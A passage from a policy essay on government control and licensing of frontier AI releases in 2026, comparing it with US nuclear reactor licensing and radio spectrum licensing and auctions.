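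On 29 September Trump met the heads of the large AI companies and published *The White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Other accounts say the six signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which appears to be the same document. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and strong internal controls, and classes it as self-regulation. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

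### Existing powers over frontier models

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law and AI written in about 2024, examined whether the executive branch could license frontier AI under existing law. It concluded that a full licensing regime would need new legislation, but that several laws already in force could support part of one.

| Power | What officials could do with it | Main limit |
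|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners get access to a model | Published software is generally exempt |
| Defense Production Act | Demand information about training; in theory, reserve scarce chips for companies that meet safety conditions | No president has allocated goods this way since the Cold War |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency | An exemption for "informational materials" might include model weights |
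| Federal contracts | Require contractors to submit models for review | Companies can avoid the condition by giving up federal money |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Sue over unfair or deceptive practices and settle for audits | Works case by case, and exists to protect consumers |

Export controls were the quickest of these. Under the Commerce Department's rules, showing controlled software to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so an export directive could cover Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. It sent one to Nvidia in August 2022 to stop sales of certain chips to China and Russia.

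The directive of 12 June worked much like such a letter, although Anthropic didn't name the legal provision behind it in its statement. If the directive was such a letter, a court might have asked whether the facts fitted the rules that allow them. Those rules deal mainly with weapons, military uses and military intelligence, whereas Amazon's report concerned weaknesses in ordinary software.

Export controls apply to foreigners, so a developer that could verify its users' nationality could keep serving Americans. Americans lost access to Claude Fable 5 only because Anthropic had no nationality checks. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need such checks.

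The exemption for published software matters more, because it means export controls mostly don't cover models whose weights anyone can download. The August framework doesn't cover them either. The government therefore has less control over models that nobody can recall than over models that a company can still switch off. A developer could avoid review by publishing its weights, though it would then lose much of the income from selling access.

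### What the law would require of a formal licence

Congress could authorize an agency to license models, but the First Amendment would still limit how the agency used that power. Courts have held that source code can be speech, and in the 1990s they struck down export rules against publishing encryption software as prior restraints, meaning restrictions on speech before it takes place. According to the Institute for Law and AI's memorandum, the government's case is stronger for model weights, because weights are instructions to a computer that no human can read, but it is unclear whether courts will agree.

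If courts treat publishing weights as speech, a licence to publish would need strict safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must act quickly, go to court to block a film and prove there that the law doesn't protect it. A licence to sell access to a closed model would be easier to defend, since the government already restricts exports of private software with few First Amendment problems, unless the licence depended on the political views expressed in the model's output. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly demand changes to those views.

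Administrative law also requires an agency to have authority from Congress. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has required that authority to be clear when an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance, so using an old law to license AI would be risky. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and give reasons, and a court can overturn an arbitrary decision. Before withdrawing a licence, the agency must usually give the holder written notice of the problem and a chance to fix it, unless public safety requires faster action.

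The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of these duties and from ordinary court review. This makes export controls convenient for officials, but it leaves companies with less protection against wrong or unfair decisions. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, for example that the government denied it due process. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges deciding a due process claim weigh what the company stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far better procedures would reduce it, and the government's interest in acting without those procedures.

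In an emergency, officials may act first and hold the hearing later, so a court might have accepted the speed of the June directive. The government's failure to explain its concern would have been harder to defend, because a company can't answer a concern it hasn't been told about. Companies can't rely on Executive Order 14409 for this argument, because it gives them no rights they can enforce against the government.

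A fair argument for the informal route is that writing a rule and taking comments on it can easily take a year, while the leading developers release new models every few months. But this only explains why officials might need a short emergency power. Two days before the directive, Anthropic had itself proposed a statutory power to block releases, and the Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions if they came with disclosure and access to the courts.

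### Licensing or self-regulation

Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, argued as soon as Trump signed the order that it would create an involuntary licensing regime. By late June he thought his prediction had come true. He pointed out in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. The Center for American Progress, which is well to the left of Ball, came to the same view in August, arguing that the steps taken together amount to licensing even though no single one does.

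Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) mostly welcomes the joint commitment in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. He describes it as a voluntary document that leads towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions open. This contradicts the licensing claim less than it seems to, because Londono was writing in October about what the companies had promised one another and the president, while the other two were writing about what officials had done between June and August.

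The measures differ in whether a company could lawfully ignore them:

| Measure | Was compliance a legal duty? | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Directive on Fable 5, 12–30 June | Yes | No customers |
| Directive on Mythos 5, 12–30 June | Yes | No customers until 26 June, then selected American organisations |
| Request about GPT-5.6, 26 June–9 July | No | About 20 companies |
| August framework | No | The government and trusted partners first |
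| September accord | No | No known limit |

Only the directive was strictly a licence requirement. For 18 days, Anthropic could not lawfully offer the two models to foreigners without official permission. OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request about GPT-5.6, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best product in one evening. "De facto licensing" fairly describes June and July, when the threat was recent. The term describes the accord poorly, unless officials use the accord's terms to decide which models to hold back.

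Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains how the framework could become compulsory without another threat. The test for whether a model is covered is classified, so a developer can find out only by asking. The government also helps choose who gets early access, which makes taking part commercially valuable. Developers could instead ignore the framework, since nothing in it forces them to come forward, but Reddy thinks this is unlikely after June. The clearest way to test this would be for a leading developer to refuse an official request and release its model anyway, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tried that summer.

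### Secrecy and chosen partners

The government can easily justify keeping its hacking test secret, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published test, and attackers could learn from it which weaknesses worried the NSA. These reasons don't apply to the procedure, the deadlines or the rules for choosing partners. Drug regulators, for example, protect companies' trade secrets but publish what an applicant has to prove.

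The choice of partners is the easiest part to abuse. The list of about 20 organisations with early access to GPT-5.6 was not public, and there was no way to apply, according to the law firm Steptoe. Those organisations had nearly two weeks with a model that their competitors couldn't use. A security company could use that time to find weaknesses in its customers' systems before anyone else did. The Center for American Progress imagines a worse case, in which the Republican Party gets early access before an election and the Democratic Party doesn't. It also points out that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a model from a competitor in which his family had invested. It gives no evidence that either has happened.

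The treatment of Anthropic raises a more concrete suspicion, that the government was targeting the company. Reddy recounts that Anthropic had been fighting the Defense Department since February over its designation as a "supply chain risk", which came after it raised concerns about the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Steptoe, Ball couldn't tell whether the June directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The request to OpenAI two weeks later supports the caution explanation, since OpenAI had no comparable dispute with the government. But OpenAI received a request before its launch and kept some customers, whereas Anthropic received an order after its launch and lost all of them. Even the Center for American Progress allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration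 might have done the same.

Published criteria would help settle such suspicions and would also protect companies from one another. Amazon, whose report led to the directive, invests in Anthropic and also develops its own models. Nothing indicates that Amazon meant to harm a competitor, but a company could do so fairly easily under a system with no stated standard of proof.

### Releases and the number of developers

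None of these measures reduced the number of frontier developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept training models and made the products in question generally available within three weeks. The directive did affect research at Anthropic, where many foreign-born employees needed the models for their work. If a ban had lasted a year, the company could have lost staff and perhaps its place at the frontier.

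Anthropic also had older models to sell throughout June, which a start-up would have lacked. For a newcomer, testing may be less of a burden than getting two cabinet secretaries to discuss its release date. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100 chips for automated attacks on GPT-5.6's safeguards. That would cost about $1.4 million even at $2 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for the faster H100, and a newcomer could raise that much.

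Smaller developers also know less about the rules. They have complained that the framework is unpublished, according to Fortune (2026), whereas the large companies at the White House at least took part in discussions about it. A small developer approaching the frontier can't easily tell whether its next model will count as state-of-the-art or how long a review would take, and investors may demand a higher return because of that uncertainty. If officials began to clear established companies quickly and leave newcomers waiting, they would create a de facto cap on the number of developers. So far, though, the framework exempts newcomers that publish their weights.

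The small number of developers made this kind of control possible. Officials needed only one directive and one request to determine how two of the three leading American developers released their best models. They could not have negotiated the same way with hundreds of companies, and they had no comparable power over Moonshot AI, whose model could write the same exploit code as Fable.

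## Nuclear reactor licensing as a precedent

In the summer of 2026 the US government controlled the release of AI models with no published criteria and hardly any procedure. It licenses nuclear reactors under extensive published criteria and detailed procedures. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and run reactors if they had a federal licence. The Atomic Energy Commission both issued the licences and promoted nuclear power until 1974, when Congress gave the licensing to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The law doesn't limit the number of reactors or the number of companies that design them. But American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, and only a few companies still sell them. If licensing caused this, that is a reason to worry about licensing AI.

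### Two permits or one

Under the original procedure, a company needs a construction permit to build a plant and later an operating licence to run it. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the company has to describe the design and the site, analyse hypothetical accidents, and explain which features would prevent them or make them less harmful. It must also show that it is technically qualified to run the plant. The backgrounder also lists an antitrust review, but Congress exempted new plants from it in 2005.

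NRC staff check the application against the regulations. An independent panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives its own opinion, and the agency must hold a public hearing before it grants a construction permit. To get an operating licence, the company goes through much of this again with its final design. It has to give the NRC "reasonable assurance" that the public will have adequate protection, but it doesn't have to prove that an accident is impossible.

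The two-step procedure licensed 98 per cent of the American plants now running, according to Third Way, a think tank. Its weakness is that a company starts building from a preliminary design and settles the last safety questions only at the end, as Reuters Events' *US one-step license gains rely on comprehensive build plan* explains. A Long Island utility spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham plant, but the plant never sold power commercially because the state and county governments refused to take part in evacuation planning.

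In 1989 the NRC added a combined licence, which covers construction and, with conditions, operation. The licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass before the company may load fuel. A vendor can also have a standard design certified for 15 years without naming a site, and a utility can have a site approved without naming a design. A company that uses both in its application doesn't have to reargue the questions those approvals settled.

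### NuScale's application

NuScale, an Oregon company, designed a small reactor in which the cooling water circulates without pumps. Its executive McGough (2014) told Congress that the company had been talking to the NRC since April 2008. NuScale applied for certification in December 2016. The application was 12,000 pages long, with another 2 million pages of supporting material, according to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*.

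The NRC finished its technical review of NuScale's reactor design in August 2020, within the 42 months it had planned. NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) attributes much of the effort to an unfinished design. NuScale hadn't completed the piping design or some tests of the valves in the emergency cooling system. When the tests led to design changes, reviewers had to revisit finished work. The two sides kept a list of especially difficult problems, which reached 29. The agency also admits that it gave NuScale no estimate of what the review would cost and noticed too late that it had exceeded its internal estimates. NuScale complained that the burden grew from one applicant to the next and asked for an appeal process. The NRC refused, saying that applicants could already take disputes to senior managers.

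The NRC certified NuScale's reactor design in January 2023. It was the seventh design cleared in the United States, according to Fortune (2023). By then NuScale had raised the reactor's power by more than half and was applying for approval again. IEER (2023), a research group critical of nuclear power, reported that the NRC had begun a partial review of the new design without promising to accept the application. The NRC approved that design in May 2025, two months early and 17 years after the first talks. A buyer would still need a permit to build it, which at the time could take another 30 months or more, according to Utility Dive.

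The NRC charges applicants by the hour. The table converts the staff hours in the NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) to dollars at the 2024 rate of $317 an hour, and adds contractor costs where the NRC gives a figure.

| Review | Average staff hours | Average cost | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design certification | 179,395 | $57 million | $34–82 million |
| Combined licence | 89,261 | $33 million | $17–65 million |
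| Early site permit | 29,104 | $12 million | $7–26 million |

NuScale says it spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labour preparing its application, many times the average fee. In *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews*, Bradford (2015) argued on the NRC's behalf that most such spending goes on developing and testing a reactor, which a vendor would have to do anyway. This is partly right, since a vendor would need to test a reactor's valves to sell it, but some of the 2 million supporting pages surely existed only because the NRC might ask for them. The cost of licensing a new design therefore lies somewhere between the fee and $500 million, and NuScale's figures don't show where.

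Hourly charges are hardest on developers of unusual designs. In a reply to Bradford, Rod Adams, who had run a small reactor company, pointed out that a developer could pay $5,600 an hour to teach 20 regulators how its technology works. An AI company with an unfamiliar way of training models would have the same problem if its regulator charged by the hour.

### Inspectors, fees and INPO

The NRC keeps supervising a plant for as long as it runs. According to the NRC, each plant has at least two resident inspectors, who visit control rooms, read logs and watch the operators work. The inspectors have offices at the plant and live nearby. An early NRC report describes them walking around without an escort and fetching documents themselves. Specialists from regional offices cover subjects that the resident inspectors don't know well enough.

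The government began placing inspectors at plants as an experiment in 1974, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. There were twenty in 1978. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the NRC expanded the programme to every operating site within two years. Congress worried from the start that inspectors would grow too close to the people they watched. The NRC therefore reassigns them after at most seven years, as Occupational Health & Safety's *Resident Inspectors Chosen for New Vogtle Units* (2019) notes. Several proposals would place similar inspectors at AI developers.

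The nuclear industry pays for most of the NRC's budget. The agency's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) requires it to collect $819 million in fees towards a budget of $972 million. About $188 million comes from hourly charges and the rest from annual fees. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees* puts the annual fee for an operating power reactor at $5.6 million. A large reactor that sold 8 million megawatt-hours a year at $40 each would earn $320 million, so the fee would be less than 2 per cent of its revenue.

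The NRC can also order a plant to shut down. It ordered Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania to shut down in March 1987 after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years.

The industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), had already warned the plant's owner about its management. Utilities founded INPO in 1979 because they feared another accident at any plant could close all of them. Its teams of experienced staff visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the heads of the other utilities, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how the owner of Peach Bottom resisted this pressure for years. The company's top executives left only after the NRC had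 closed the plant and INPO had written a scathing letter to the board.

INPO is an encouraging example for people who want AI companies to police one another, but it was backed by a regulator that could close a plant. Its members also had little reason to keep safety methods from one another. Most American utilities were regional monopolies in the 1980s and didn't compete for customers, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do.

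### Why the orders stopped

American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The decline began before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and stricter licensing might have started it. A court ruling in 1971 forced the Atomic Energy Commission to review each plant's environmental effects much more thoroughly, and safety rules were multiplying at the same time.

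The best-known study of reactor costs is *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016). It compares the overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction, of 349 reactors in seven countries. Among American reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before Three Mile Island, the cost per kilowatt rose by 187 per cent. Reactors finished after the accident cost from $1,800 to $11,000 per kilowatt. In South Korea, costs fell by about half between 1971 and 2008. South Korea also licenses its reactors, but a single state-owned utility built the same designs repeatedly.

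Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler replied in 2017 that nobody had independently checked the Korean figures, and that overnight costs hide the price of delay. The second objection matters a great deal here. If a company borrows evenly over T years at a yearly interest rate r, a plant with an overnight cost of C ends up costing

C × (e^(r × T) − 1) ÷ (r × T)

where e is the constant 2.718. The table gives the interest as a share of the overnight cost.

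| Construction time | 5% interest | 12% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 14% | 37% |
| 10 years | 30% | 93% |

Doubling the construction time alone adds 16 percentage points to the cost, and the higher interest rate alone adds 23, but together they add about 80. About half of the extra interest in this example therefore comes from the combination of the two. Interest rates passed 12 per cent around 1980, when many plants were running years late.

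In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that later American plants built to the same standard design cost more than the first, although repeating a job usually makes it less expensive. More than half of the increase in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Regulation contributed to these, since some of the extra supervision was there to satisfy the NRC. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that. Workers on recent projects did as little as one thirteenth of the work per hour that the industry had expected.

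Growth in electricity demand had also slowed sharply. Until 1973 electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year, enough to double in a decade, and utilities ordered plants accordingly. Growth then fell to roughly 3 per cent, which adds only a third in a decade. In these years utilities also cancelled coal plants, which the NRC doesn't license.

By 2022 the NRC had finished reviewing applications for combined licences for 14 new reactors, and it approved them all. Utilities have completed only two, at Vogtle in Georgia, for more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The owners of two more licensed reactors in South Carolina, with the same design, gave up in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. NuScale lost its first customer, a group of utilities in Utah, in November 2023, after the expected price of its electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. NuScale was still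 waiting for the NRC to approve its more powerful design, but the NRC hadn't refused it. Cheap natural gas and bad construction management harmed these companies more than any licence refusal.

Licensing made American reactors more expensive and slower to build, but slow growth in demand, high interest rates and poor management would probably have ended the boom anyway. No study separates these causes cleanly. The number of vendors shrank mainly because utilities stopped ordering reactors. Four American companies had supplied nearly all the large reactors. In 2000 one of them, Westinghouse, took over the nuclear business of another, Combustion Engineering. New companies have entered since, but the best known, NuScale, TerraPower and X-energy, all received federal money. The Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* credits NuScale's progress to more than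 $400 million in federal spending on small reactors since 2014.

### Faster licensing since 2024

Congress wrote the ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, to make licensing cheaper and quicker. Developers of advanced reactors now pay $154 an hour for much of the NRC's work, according to ANS's *NRC news*, while others pay $337. At the lower rate, an average design certification would cost about $28 million.

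In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its regulations, decide on new reactors within 18 months and cap its fees. The caps took effect in August 2026. Once an applicant reaches the cap, the agency earns nothing from further hours of review, so reviewers have a reason to finish quickly but also to stop asking questions.

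The NRC granted three construction permits for advanced reactors in 2026:

| Project | Reactor | Formal review | Permit | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraPower, Wyoming | 345 MW, sodium-cooled | 22 months | March | Under construction since April |
| Tennessee Valley Authority, Clinch River | 300 MW, boiling-water | 14 months | September | Needs an operating licence |
| Dow and X-energy, Texas | Four of 80 MW, gas-cooled | 18 months | November | Dow hasn't decided whether to build |

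The NRC (2026) says TerraPower's approval was the first for a commercial reactor in nearly ten years. The chemical company Dow still has to finish the engineering for its plant and judge whether it can afford it, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). All three projects used the old two-step procedure, so they will need another approval before they can operate.

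These reviews are much shorter than NuScale's, but the comparison makes the reforms look more effective than they were. A construction permit requires only a preliminary design, and the Tennessee Valley Authority had held a site permit for Clinch River since 2019. Still, Congress and the president can evidently speed up a licensing agency when they want to.

It is too early to tell how faster licensing has affected safety, since none of the new plants has operated. Under a rule from October, hearings will start while the staff are still reviewing an application, and most should finish in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). That change looks harmless, but one made in November is more worrying. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*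 (2026) reports that it narrows the independent safety committee's work to novel designs and major safety issues. The NRC is doing all this with fewer people, partly because many accepted the administration's offer to resign.

In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, counted 27 rulemakings under the order. They asked whether anyone had studied the combined effect on safety, and what result would make the NRC restore a rule it had removed. They were particularly concerned about a plan to drop the rule that plants must keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable.

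### Which parts would work for AI

Some features of reactor licensing suit frontier AI well. The NRC supervises fewer than a hundred operating power reactors, which are hard to hide and need a fuel that governments track. Frontier training also takes place at a few very large sites and depends on chips from a few suppliers. In both fields, a single accident could harm people far away who had no say. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests borrowing the two-step procedure and the requirement to build in protection against accidents. For AI, that could mean keeping a model disconnected from outside networks and preventing it from copying itself elsewhere.

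The two-step process doesn't fit AI neatly, however. A half-built reactor contains no fuel and can't melt down, so the NRC can safely leave the final decision until the plant is ready. But an AI model is already worth stealing when it is half-trained, and its developer may use it internally long before asking to sell it. The equivalent of an operating licence would therefore have to come before internal use. Amodei's comparison of later AI systems with weapons-grade material fits this problem better than a comparison with power plants, because a model, like that material, can be stolen.

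The NRC also has an agreed measure of risk. Engineers use the failure rates of pumps and valves, along with decades of experience, to estimate how often a design would suffer core damage. The agency's goal is less than once in 10,000 years of operation for each reactor. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model. Reviewers faced 29 especially hard problems with NuScale's reactor, even though it used familiar physics.

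Speed is a bigger obstacle, and Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. If training efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given capability falls about 47-fold during a 42-month review. Even in the 14 months that Clinch River took, it falls 3.6-fold. A regulator that took that long would often be judging models that competitors abroad could already match with far less compute.

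Reactor designs also stay the same for years, and the rules encourage this. The NRC can't change a certified design unless the design didn't comply with the rules in force when it was certified or the public needs more protection. That helps a utility plan a plant that will run for 60 years. But an AI developer may change a model many times a year, and researchers may find a new way to misuse it the week after approval. If every change on the scale of NuScale's power increase needed a new application, the regulator would soon have a long backlog. The regulator could instead approve a company's methods for testing and changing its models, and keep inspectors on site to check that the company follows them.

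## Radio spectrum licences as a precedent

Congress let officials decide how many companies could use a given band of radio frequencies, whereas it never fixed the number of companies that may run nuclear reactors. For mobile phones, officials at first allowed only two companies in each city. This is a rare case in which the government capped the number of companies for years and then loosened the cap.

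### Interference and Coase's objection

When two nearby stations transmit on the same frequency, a receiver picks up both signals, and listeners may not be able to make out either. American law required a licence to transmit from 1912, but officials couldn't refuse one, and in 1926 a court ruled that they couldn't hold stations to an assigned frequency either. Stations changed frequency and raised their power as they liked until Congress created a licensing commission in 1927. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over its work in 1934. In 1943 the Supreme Court defended the system on the ground that only a limited number of stations can broadcast without interfering with one another.

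The economist Ronald Coase attacked this reasoning in 1959. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011) covers his argument in detail. Coase pointed out that land and labour are scarce too, but governments don't usually decide who may use them. A government could define the right to use a frequency, sell it, and let the owners trade. A station that wanted more power could pay its neighbour to accept some interference. *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (Fraser Institute, 2023) quotes a passage in which Coase saw no reason why the FCC, rather than prices, should choose between the police, a taxi firm and a film company that wanted to keep in touch with its stars.

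Coase also thought regulators should try to get the most value out of the airwaves instead of trying to minimise interference. Regulators can prevent all interference by leaving most channels empty, and American regulators largely did this. Hazlett and colleagues calculate that 83 per cent of local television channels carried no broadcast even after the switch to digital. When Coase presented his ideas to the FCC in 1959, a commissioner asked him whether it was "all a big joke", according to Reason's *Ronald Coase vs. the Broadcast Monopolists*.

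Interference limits how many people can use one frequency in one place at one time, but it doesn't determine how many companies can run networks. Mobile networks divide a city into small cells and reuse the same frequencies in different cells, so engineers can fit in more calls by making the cells smaller. Officials can also reassign frequencies from other users to mobile networks. Officials choose how much spectrum to set aside for mobile networks and how much each network gets, and the first amount divided by the second is the number of networks.

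### Hearings, lotteries and auctions

A government that caps the number of licences has to choose among the applicants. For decades the FCC did this through comparative hearings, in which each applicant tried to persuade officials that it would serve the public best. This favoured applicants who had good lawyers, made attractive promises and could wait. Hearings took 720 days on average, according to the FCC.

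Promises were also hard to enforce. Binmore and Klemperer (2001), in *The Biggest Auction Ever*, ask how a government should punish a company that turns out to be less creative than it promised. They advised the British government on mobile licences, so they had reason to prefer auctions, but the difficulty is real. Spain and Sweden chose mobile operators by comparing business plans, and both ended up in litigation. Britain had used the same method in the early 1990s, and the winners paid about £40,000 each for licences that became extremely valuable.

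An AI agency that had to pick four developers from ten would probably start with something like a comparative hearing, because it would want to read their safety plans. It would have even less evidence to judge by than the FCC had, because the plans would be for models that nobody had built yet.

In 1982, Congress allowed the FCC to use lotteries instead. Anyone with a plausible application could win a licence worth millions, and the agency received nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences. Winning depended on luck and a willingness to file a lot of paperwork, and many winners had no intention of running a phone network. One group won the licence for Cape Cod in 1989 and sold it to Southwestern Bell, a telephone company, for $41 million. The licence reached a company that could use it, but the public got nothing for it. The lotteries still took 412 days on average.

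Congress authorised auctions in 1993, and the FCC held the first in July 1994, selling ten paging licences for $617 million. Auctions cut the average wait for a licence to 233 days. The FCC has since held more than 100 auctions and raised over $230 billion, according to the consultancy CEPA.

*Spectrum Auctions Do Not Raise the Price of Wireless Services* (Kwerel 2000) disputes the common objection that companies will recover the cost of a licence from their customers. Kwerel, an FCC economist, argues that the fee is a sunk cost. A company that has paid it will charge whatever price earns the most profit, and that price is the same whether the licence cost a billion dollars or nothing. He tested this on cellular licences that the first holders had received free and later sold. Prices for cellular service averaged 12 per cent less in the three years after a sale than in the three years before.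 They fell by 10 per cent in cities without a sale, so the buyers evidently didn't charge more to cover what they had paid.

Auctions have failed in other ways. Bidders can divide the licences among themselves without speaking to each other, and *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (Klemperer, 2000) describes an example from Germany in 1999. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz for five licences and 20 million for the other five. A new bid had to be at least 10 per cent higher, and 18.18 plus 10 per cent is almost exactly 20. Its rival T-Mobil understood this as an offer to split the licences and bid 20 million for the first five. The auction ended after two rounds, and each company won half the licences.

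A more basic problem for AI is that an auction selects the companies that expect to make the most money. This is a reasonable test for phone networks, since a company usually profits by attracting customers. But an AI developer that planned to spend heavily on safety or hold back a dangerous model would expect less profit and bid less. An auction would therefore favour the developers in the greatest hurry, unless licence conditions made them all equally careful.

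### The American cellular duopoly

In 1981 the FCC decided to license two cellular networks in each area. It thought the available frequencies could support only two and that two would provide some competition, according to *Concerns About Competition in the Cellular Telephone Service Industry* (1992), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. In each of 734 areas, one licence went to the local telephone company and the other to a company with no connection to it.

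Reserving a licence for the telephone company gave an established business a place in a market that might replace its own. It also made that licence easier to get. In the 30 largest cities, telephone companies filed 52 applications for the licences reserved for them and often settled among themselves, leaving only one applicant for a licence. Other companies filed 141 applications for the other 30 licences, and more of these went to hearings.

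The service grew quickly, from about 92,000 subscribers in 1984 to 7.6 million in 1991. But the GAO found that the two companies' prices for their cheapest packages were very close, and often nearly identical, in about two-thirds of the markets. In the rest, they differed by more than 10 per cent, and by 22 per cent on average.

Companies may charge identical prices because they are cooperating or because competition is perfect, and telling which requires knowing what the service costs to provide. The FCC didn't collect that information, and the GAO found no evidence that the states routinely did. The GAO found no evidence of collusion, but it concluded that prices were unlikely to be competitive in a market with two sellers and no possibility of a third. FCC officials didn't want to study the question because they thought it would take staff away from licensing new services.

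Parker and Roller (1997), in *Collusive Conduct in Duopolies*, used the cellular licences to test how competitive a market with two firms is. They found that prices weren't competitive, and that multimarket contact and cross-ownership help explain why. Multimarket contact means that the same companies faced each other in several cities, so a company that cut its price in one city could expect its rival to retaliate in all of them. Cross-ownership means that companies that competed in one place owned a business together in another.

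Frontier AI developers have some similar ties, such as Amazon's and SpaceX's to Anthropic. These may not matter much with ten developers, but if a cap left only three or four, a regulator would need to know who owned shares in whom.

The FCC also let any number of resellers buy airtime from the two networks and sell it to the public. This created more brands, but the GAO didn't expect it to lower prices generally, because every reseller depended on the same two suppliers. Companies that build products on a frontier model are in much the same position. A government could point to thousands of firms offering AI services even if three developers set the price of the models those firms used.

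By 1995 the FCC itself called the duopoly "less than fully competitive". It had set aside another 143 megahertz for mobile services, and in March 1995 it sold 99 licences that let new companies compete with the cellular networks. The table shows Kwerel's figures for the change in the cheapest price of 160 minutes of calls around that time, in cities where neither cellular licence had recently changed hands.

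| Year | From the year before to the year after | From the three years before to the three years after |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | +3% | +1% |
| 1991 | −1% | −2% |
| 1992 | −3% | −2% |
| 1994 | −3% | −12% |
| 1995 | −13% | −14% |

Prices hardly moved under the duopoly and then fell when competitors arrived. The largest one-year fall in Kwerel's data, 32 per cent, was at one of the old networks in Washington, where the first of the new ones opened in November 1995. (The old network also changed owners that year.)

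Competition was probably a major cause, but it's unclear from these figures how much of the fall it explains. The new licences covered the whole country, so no city still had only two licences and could serve as a comparison. The cellular companies were also switching to digital equipment, which could carry many more calls on the same frequencies. By about 1999, more than three-quarters of Americans lived in areas with at least five competing mobile companies, according to the FCC.

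### What a licence is worth

The Cournot model, used earlier to work out how many developers a market has room for, can also show how much licensees gain from a cap. Suppose N companies sell the same product. The price is

P = 100 − Q

where Q is the total amount they sell, and each unit costs 20 to produce. Each company chooses how much to sell, q, while taking the others' sales as given.

If a company sells one more unit, it earns the price minus the cost on that unit, which is 80 − Q. But the extra unit also lowers the price by 1, and the company loses that on each of the q units it was already selling. It stops expanding when the gain equals the loss:

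80 − Q = q

All the companies are alike, so Q = N × q, and therefore

q = 80 ÷ (N + 1)

The profit on each unit is 80 − Q, which equals q. The price is therefore 20 + q, and each company's profit is q × q. With two companies, each sells 26.7 units at a price of 46.7 and makes a profit of 711.

The last two columns of the table show what a further licence would be worth to each side. A third company would cut each licensee's profit from 711 to 400. Blocking it is therefore worth 311 to each licensee, or 622 to the two together, whereas the third company would pay at most 400 for a licence.

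| Licensees | Price | Profit of each | Value to all licensees of blocking one more | Value to the newcomer of getting in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1,600 | 889 | 711 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 711 | 622 | 400 |
| 3 | 40 | 400 | 432 | 256 |
| 4 | 36 | 256 | 313 | 178 |

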